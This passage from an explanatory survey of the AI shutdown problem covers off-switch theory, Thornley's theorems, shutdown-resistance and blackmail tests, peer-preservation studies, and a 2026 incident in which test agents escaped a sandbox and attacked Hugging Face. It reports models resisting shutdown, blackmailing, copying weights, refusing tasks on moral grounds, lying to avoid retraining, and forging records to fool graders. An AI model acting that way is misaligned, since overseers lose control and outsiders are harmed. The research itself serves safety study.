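| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Any error at all |

A more confident machine therefore tolerates fewer human mistakes. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But in the game, the machine estimates how often the human errs. A system that had read about the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries might well estimate that a crew under pressure errs more than 10% of the time, and a 95% confident system would then stop asking.

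Designers also cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that doubts more than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their calculations assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people's errors follow one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

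The more serious problem is that the machine may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues had already considered an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and work hard to find out. It would still resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them, because its uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that satisfaction is the wrong goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

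The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much about the action as the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may then avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Suppose the planning system has received a report that engineers have cleared the road, and the commander hasn't seen it. The commander, reasoning correctly from what he knows, would switch the system off, so the system serves him better by sending the convoy without asking.

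The 2024 analysis shows that allowing limited communication between the machine and its operator can make the machine defer less. This is probably the most uncomfortable result for an operator. Military AI systems are useful largely because they handle more data than their users can, so an operator who sees one bypass the switch can't tell whether it had information the operator lacked or had a bad goal.

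### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked why one design after another had failed. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proved three theorems about agents that are competent enough to be useful. In this work, saying that an agent "prefers" one option to another means only that it reliably chooses the first, whether or not it feels anything.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, most of them mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and favour better odds of getting what it prefers. The most debatable is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with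 the button as such.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem shows how rare such a lack of preference is. An agent that discovers facts, for example, might have a short run or a long one, and find between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

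The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it also sees no value in an extra day on which it finds nothing, it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers could make agents impatient, but an agent that cares only about the next moment isn't much use.

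Thornley meant the theorems to guide the search for solutions, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. The obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this gives much assurance, because it leaves loopholes, as a penalty does. An agent punished for blocking the button might still build a decoy or get another agent to block the real one. Nobody can yet confirm that a trained agent has learned a general aversion to tampering rather than a list of forbidden tricks, or that the aversion is strong enough to hold when the agent has much to gain by tampering.

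Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this is too pessimistic. He gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. The order changes what the dog wants. Similarly, an agent that generally prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

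Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that advanced AI will resist an urgent and well-explained order to stop, because they leave out the order itself. But his reply assumes that the agent cares somewhat about what people want, which training may fail to instil. Dogs have also been bred for obedience for thousands of years, and experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model resembles them.

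### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the condition that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Agents would instead be trained to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer finding 5 facts to finding 4 in runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts it found in each.

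People have preferences of this kind, even though it sounds incoherent. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer the mint with chips to the plain mint. No set of scores can represent this, because pistachio's score would have to equal those of both mints, which differ. The proposed agent goes further, since no improvement, however large, would make it prefer one length to another.

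Thornley proves that, with some other conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. It won't give up anything to delay or hasten a shutdown. This holds even if training has gone badly and the agent wants only paperclips. Thornley therefore offers the proposal as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail to make an agent that does what people want and also fail to make it dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley hopes that a simple condition on lengths is easier to train than either of those, because it doesn't depend on complicated human wishes.

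The training method makes the agent repeat almost the same task many times and reduces its reward for choosing a run length it has chosen before. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, after four long runs another long run earns about 66% as much as an equally good short one. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose earlier, so it can't alternate between them. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can in a run of that length.

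Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this on two kinds of system in *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*. The first were small agents that collect coins in a grid and can delay their shutdown by entering a certain square. In grids they hadn't seen before, the trained agents chose fairly randomly how long to run before shutdown, scoring about 0.75 where 1 is perfectly random. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in the run length they chose than agents trained in the ordinary way, which surprised the researchers.

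The second group was two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each on 2,048 written problems that offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then gave the models 500 problems of a kind missing from the training, in which a model could give up points to make a longer run more likely. For example, a model might face equal chances of a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 20, an average of 15. By giving up 1 point, it could raise the chance of the long run to 90%, for an average of 18. A model that maximises its average score would give up the point, but one that ignores length would not, because it would end up a point worse off whether the run was short or long.

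| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying for a longer run | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The most encouraging result is that the training carried over to a new kind of problem. But a 30% chance of accepting a lower score to postpone shutdown is still far from zero. Llama also generalized too far and became reluctant to postpone shutdown even when doing so didn't affect its score or improved it at every length. In an earlier version of the experiment, the problems gave the model the option of influencing a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often a smaller Llama model did this from 91% to 47%.

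Thorstad's main complaint is that the neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose a grid agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 101 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run. The neutral agent in effect picks at random, with equal odds, and averages 51. The researchers' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by "useful". They avoid that measure because an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and that preference might lead it to resist shutdown.

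Some of this loss is part of what makes the agent safe, since operators may not want it to keep itself running whenever it predicts a benefit. In other uses the loss could be serious. If being shot down counts as a shutdown, a neutral drone would have no reason to use fuel to avoid enemy fire. Its designers would need a way to distinguish the endings it should avoid from those it should accept.

Like utility indifference, the proposal also doesn't guarantee that the agent will build only systems that people can shut down. Cullen and colleagues reply that the easiest system for an agent to build is an exact copy of itself, which would be neutral too. They add that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its work from people who might stop it. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps much if a task gives the agent an independent reason to write ordinary control software, as with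 the cranes.

### How far this has reached real systems

No published experiment has shown any of the four designs working in a frontier model. The 2026 experiments used two language models with about 8 billion weights each, small by current standards, which chose between labelled options in a written problem. Neither had tools, a long task or a real way to interfere with its operators. Utility indifference and the off-switch game remain mostly mathematics. Q-learning is a working method, but it isn't how today's leading language models are produced.

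Newer work may narrow the gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of the five requirements from 2015, with an extension for the requirement about building new systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could let researchers try such designs on realistic work. Until they do, whether a frontier model accepts being switched off depends on its ordinary training and the instructions it receives.

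## 2024 to 2026: Tests of whether language models resist shutdown

Researchers test whether a model accepts being switched off by giving it a job in a simulated environment, telling it that a shutdown is coming, and recording what it does. They repeat the test many times because a model can respond differently to the same text.

A good test measures a model's propensity as well as its capability, a distinction that Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) draw in *Lessons from a Chimp*. A model that disables an off switch on request has shown only capability. Early tests often blurred the two. In 2024 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave several models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then read that their developers wanted something different, and some took steps to achieve the original goal anyway,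 such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, point out that this could be ordinary instruction-following, since Apollo had told the models to succeed at all costs.

### Maths problems and a shutdown order

In a later and much larger test, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models for the safety group Palisade Research (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026). Each model had to fetch and solve a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine, so a model that complied with the shutdown could not finish the series.

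Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism and kept working. The rate varied widely between models, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) even when explicitly instructed not to.

The wording of the shutdown instruction made a large difference. After critics called the early versions unclear, Palisade wrote a stricter one, reproduced in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade told the models that they "MUST" allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Most models then resisted less often. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged some shutdowns, and Grok 4's sabotage rate rose from 93% to 97% of trials.

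The position of the shutdown instruction also affected whether models obeyed it. A language model usually receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing rules, followed by messages from the user. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a user message. This is awkward for operators, who would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

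### Was the order ambiguous?

The main objection came from two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025). In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the test and ran 1,000 trials of each version on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
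|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown might come and it must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

In the other 93% of shutdowns in the first row, Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, as a conscientious employee might, so 93% is not its sabotage rate. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which means the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Some failures in the second row were more serious, including attempts to disable the shutdown.

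The model's written reasoning suggests why it failed to comply. In every failure after the advance warning, the model wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume that the warning is a trick. A reader preferred the comparison of a maths quiz, where a student told by the examiner to let a visitor take their pen would not hide it.

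Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with their clearest wording, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in any of its 500 trials. For these three models, the conflict between two instructions explains much of the original result.

Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behavior less well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test that model, and Palisade's stricter instruction is clear by ordinary standards. They tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, which they took as more evidence that models are oversensitive to phrasing. They are probably right, but if a model obeys one clear order and ignores another, the fault is in the model rather than the order. Their wording also had the advantage of telling the model to keep asking for problems, which they included because Gemini sometimes took accepting a shutdown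 to mean doing nothing.

A model that complied in every trial could still resist shutdown on rare occasions. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resisting each shutdown, 1,000 trials would show no resistance about 37% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 leading models from several developers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers put each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless goal such as serving American interests, and let it read sensitive information and send emails. Every model took harmful action in at least some of the experiments. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it.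 Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers designed the story to lead the model to blackmail. The story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the researchers acknowledged in the study's supplementary material. The experiment therefore shows that models can choose blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

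Anthropic also ran a version without an assigned goal, in which the replacement had the same aims as the model it was replacing. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in a reader's comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new model had the same aims, or reasoned that their removal must be a mistake because they had served the company well. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

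A later result makes the danger look smaller. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of this behaviour to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing, and the researchers found that businesses almost never write prompts that way. This is hard to reconcile with models that resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal, but it suggests that the average AI office assistant works under very different conditions from those of the 2025 test.

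### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare this field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

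They see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and words that imply more than the evidence supports. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him that it was blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

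They argue that a model given two conflicting orders in a shutdown test will waver between them, and that the result sounds menacing only because one of the orders is to shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

Their critique appeared in July 2025, before Schlatter and colleagues published their full results, and parts of it no longer hold. The evidence now comes from a test with 100,000 trials, so it is more than anecdotal, and one model defied an explicit order 97 times out of 100, which is too consistent to call wavering. But the dessert experiment would still be worth running on Grok 4. If the model ignored any order to stop halfway through a job, its behaviour would have little to do with shutdown as such, though it would still be failing to stop when its operator told it to.

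Researchers have since added better controls. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asks whether to make the switch. The model answers in the role of either system or of an outsider, and the scores stay the same. In one published example, the open model gpt-oss-20b recommended the upgrade when it answered as the replacement or the outsider. As the system in use, it argued for keeping itself, citing integration and compliance problems that were not in the prompt. This design isolates the effect of the role, which the blackmail story could not do. But it tests only what a model recommends, and a person whose job was at stake might argue similarly.

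### Models that protected other models

In the spring of 2026, Potter, Crispino and colleagues in Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models would also act to save *other* models. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to assess a second model's work or manage the server that held the second model's weights. If the tested model did its job honestly, the second model would be shut down. The instructions did not ask the tested model to prevent this, but it could learn from its files or memory how well the two had worked together.

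All eight models protected the other model at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. The rates were lower when the other model had been uncooperative. A partner's presence also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% on average when it knew of another model.

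Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, says that an open refusal, unlike secret sabotage, gives the operator a chance to reconsider or to do the job another way. But Dietrich also says that a model that overrides an instruction on its own moral judgement is less corrigible, even if it explains itself politely.

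*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) describes a replication on five of the models, with at least 50 runs in each condition. In most scenarios, models again protected trusted partners more than untrusted ones. The researchers then replaced the second AI with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low mark. Across the four models they tried, they found no significant difference between protecting the person and protecting the machine. This is the sort of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and the result counts against the obvious explanation that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. The models may be showing software the ordinary consideration they would show a human colleague.

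The replication also casts doubt on the exact percentages. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team repeated their own test of Gemini 3 Flash unchanged, they too got different numbers. The replicators suspect that Google had altered the model without announcing it. An operator who buys access to a model over the internet may therefore be relying on test results for a version that no longer exists.

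### Survival, persistence or role-play

Palisade's researchers said in a statement quoted by Live Science that the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may have trained some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. They did not conclude that the models wanted to live. The DeepMind control supports their explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all accepted shutdown every time once they had handed in their answers. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before.

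Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat to wipe and replace the model to an instruction that already produced 100% compliance. The result therefore shows only that any wish to survive was too weak to override a very clear order. To find out whether the model has such a wish, they would have had to add the threat to the earlier wording, under which the model complied 84% of the time and compliance could have risen or fallen. They say that a mild preference for survival remains possible.

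A reader of their post argued that persistence on a task is the thing to worry about, because a model could repeat the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot in each new job. A co-author replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the operator supplies it in a prompt, the operator can also write in limits, and the model is "a powerful and dangerous tool". If training has given the model a goal that it keeps from job to job, written limits may not hold.

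The evidence from the maths test favours the author's argument about Gemini but the reader's argument about Grok 4. Grok 4 got both its goal and its limit from the prompt, but it ignored the limit.

The blackmail results look more like role-play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's older models had behaved so badly and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They attribute this to the model reading the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in science fiction would. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it had learned little about how to behave when it could take actions.

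Summerfield and colleagues had made a similar comparison with an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is fair but of limited comfort to an operator, because an agent that is only playing a role can still send real threats by email.

Neither persistence nor self-interest easily explains why some models protected others. The models doing the protecting failed at the task they had been given, and they were usually preventing another model's shutdown rather than their own. Role-play and an exaggerated idea of harm are both possible explanations. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know the reason.

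The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Clearer orders should help with a model that puts finishing its task ahead of allowing shutdown, at least if it resembles Gemini. They may not help much with a model that treats the test as a story, or one that understands the order but rejects it as wrong.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the behaviour itself. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in three kinds of scenario that gave it the chance. It did so 22% of the time on average. Anthropic had finished this model's basic training before it published the blackmail study, so the model could not have read about the test.

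The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, lowering the rate to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its values and why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples lowered the rate to about 1%.

A different set of examples worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Nobody threatened the model, and it had no tools. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

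In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted when models trained on such documents went through further reinforcement learning.

This gives some support to Thorstad's view that training can make a system care about a request to stop. It is also better evidence than a high score on a test that resembles the model's training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the blackmail story, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic used the newer methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail family of tests, though Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that it would act harmfully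 in other situations.

Teaching a model ethics may not make it obedient, however. Claude Opus 4.5 was also among the models that most often refused on ethical grounds to help shut down another AI. The newer training can't be the whole cause, since Haiku 4.5, which came before that training, refused too. But a model that has learned to act on principle may judge an operator's orders by those principles.

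Training can also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. The replication of the Berkeley study tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. Its combined rate of protecting other models was about 16%, 18% and 15%. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Measuring only weight copying would therefore have made the training look successful. The pattern may not hold for other models, since only one was followed through training.

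### Newer models in harder tests

By the spring of 2026 researchers were trying to make the tests more like real work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's research software, with opportunities to pursue aims of their own. The models did not scheme unless prompted, but some did when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed. The models rarely suspected they were being tested, so the results are more convincing evidence about everyday use than those from the maths puzzle.

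In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for scenarios in which models would fail. In one, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment on another model, and its human managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other eleven models all interfered openly in some runs, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Gemini remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. The researchers had adjusted the scenario while trying it on Gemini and Claude models, so they warn against using it to rank developers.

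These results are compatible with Krakovna's. A model can behave well on ordinary coding tasks and badly in a scenario that somebody has refined until the model fails. Operators need to know about both, because behavior on ordinary tasks indicates how often trouble will arise, and the refined scenarios show what it might look like.

A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues concerns correction more than shutdown, and has unusually good controls. They showed Claude models records in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether it had complied. The right answer was always no. In one version, the prompt said that Anthropic would train future models to avoid any behaviour marked as non-compliant. In another, it would train them to avoid behaviour marked as compliant. Each model answered 90 times per version:

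| Model | Wrong when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong when the truth would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |

The records were the same, so the stated consequence must explain most of the difference. The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models seem to have lied to protect behaviour they approved of. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline, most Claude models usually took it, but some still gave the wrong answer in up to 27% of cases. Other companies' models did much better, though the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models are known to care about.

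These models were defending their values, which in this case were good, against retraining by the people entitled to change them. Bostrom's theory predicts much the same behavior, and an operator who tested only for resistance to shutdown would miss it.

With each major model, developers also publish a system card that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations.

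## Summer 2026: Models that broke into outside systems, and how they were halted

Anthropic's disclosures followed a larger one by OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents ran in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They exploited flaws in a service that supplied them with software, reached the internet through it, and got into Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed online. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,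 and one from the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

### From the first warning to the stop order

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that could not get the files they needed started leaving notes for one another in May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

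Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the software service late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and took it offline. It installed a fresh copy, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on 8 July and had a new board by that evening.

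On 11 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 on 19 July. It was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

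| Event | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July |
|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden behaviour, about 26 May | About 54 days |
| On-call staff trace an alert to the agents, 27 June | 22 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 14 days |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days 13 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | 3 days |
| The final alert, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

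Even during the shortest of these delays, while responders looked into the final alert, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, one agent solved the challenge OpenAI had set it.

Most of the time was lost earlier. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had a largely correct description of what the agents were doing and judged that the activity could continue, so a lack of alarms does not explain the delay. Unlike the operators Wiener worried about, they had some of the information they needed, but they did not recognise what it meant.

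### What the stop order did

The attack on Hugging Face had already ended by the time of the 19 July order. METR found that many of the agents stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that it ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Some outside process probably ended their runs, but the investigators could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It did so two days after detecting the attack, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

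The order did stop the runs that were still going. OpenAI describes no agent trying to prevent responders from ending its run. The models had also stayed on OpenAI's computers, even while attacking other people's, so responders could reach them. A model running on machines its operator doesn't control would be much harder to stop.

Ending the runs did not undo what the agents had done. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July a different experimental model, in a separate test, had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access, which stopping only the original agents would not have prevented.

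Switching off the model itself took even longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the experimental model and models derived from it. It then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stop order. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company also suspended some other training after the incident.

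### Why the agents cheated

OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to its own training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded, which made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the experimental model.

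OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent, which is useful unless a task can't be done. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An agent that gave up sooner would have scored lower on some difficult tasks, but would also have had less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

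Once agents found the board, they began working on one another's projects. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the unofficial one. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

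The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions. METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could fool it.

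OpenAI had never installed that check. The agents had taken their false belief from a published paper about the test. They could have submitted their answers and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. To predict what an agent will do, an operator therefore has to consider its beliefs about its situation as well as its goals.

Better instructions might have helped. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software it uses for its commercial products could cut the tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. But METR says the original instructions already made clear that an agent should use only one specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact wording, which makes it hard for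 outsiders to judge how much the wording contributed.

### Did the agents form goals of their own?

There is a reasonable case that they did. Nobody had asked them to study the grader, forge records or break into another company. One agent began managing others and sent them hundreds of assignments. METR used an AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it classified 66 as showing a broad interest in gaining login details or shared infrastructure. This resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents also often helped one another when doing so did nothing for their own tasks.

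The agents also often recognised that people would not want them to do this. METR searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. The agents exploited the broken safety measures, which a corrigible system would at least have reported.

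But nearly all of this activity was related to the test. Of the same 100 agents, 97 aimed to get information about the grader or access to it. They were trying to pass, which is roughly what OpenAI had trained them to do, and they kept trying after legitimate means had run out. METR found that they forged records to deceive the automatic grader and evaded automatic security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

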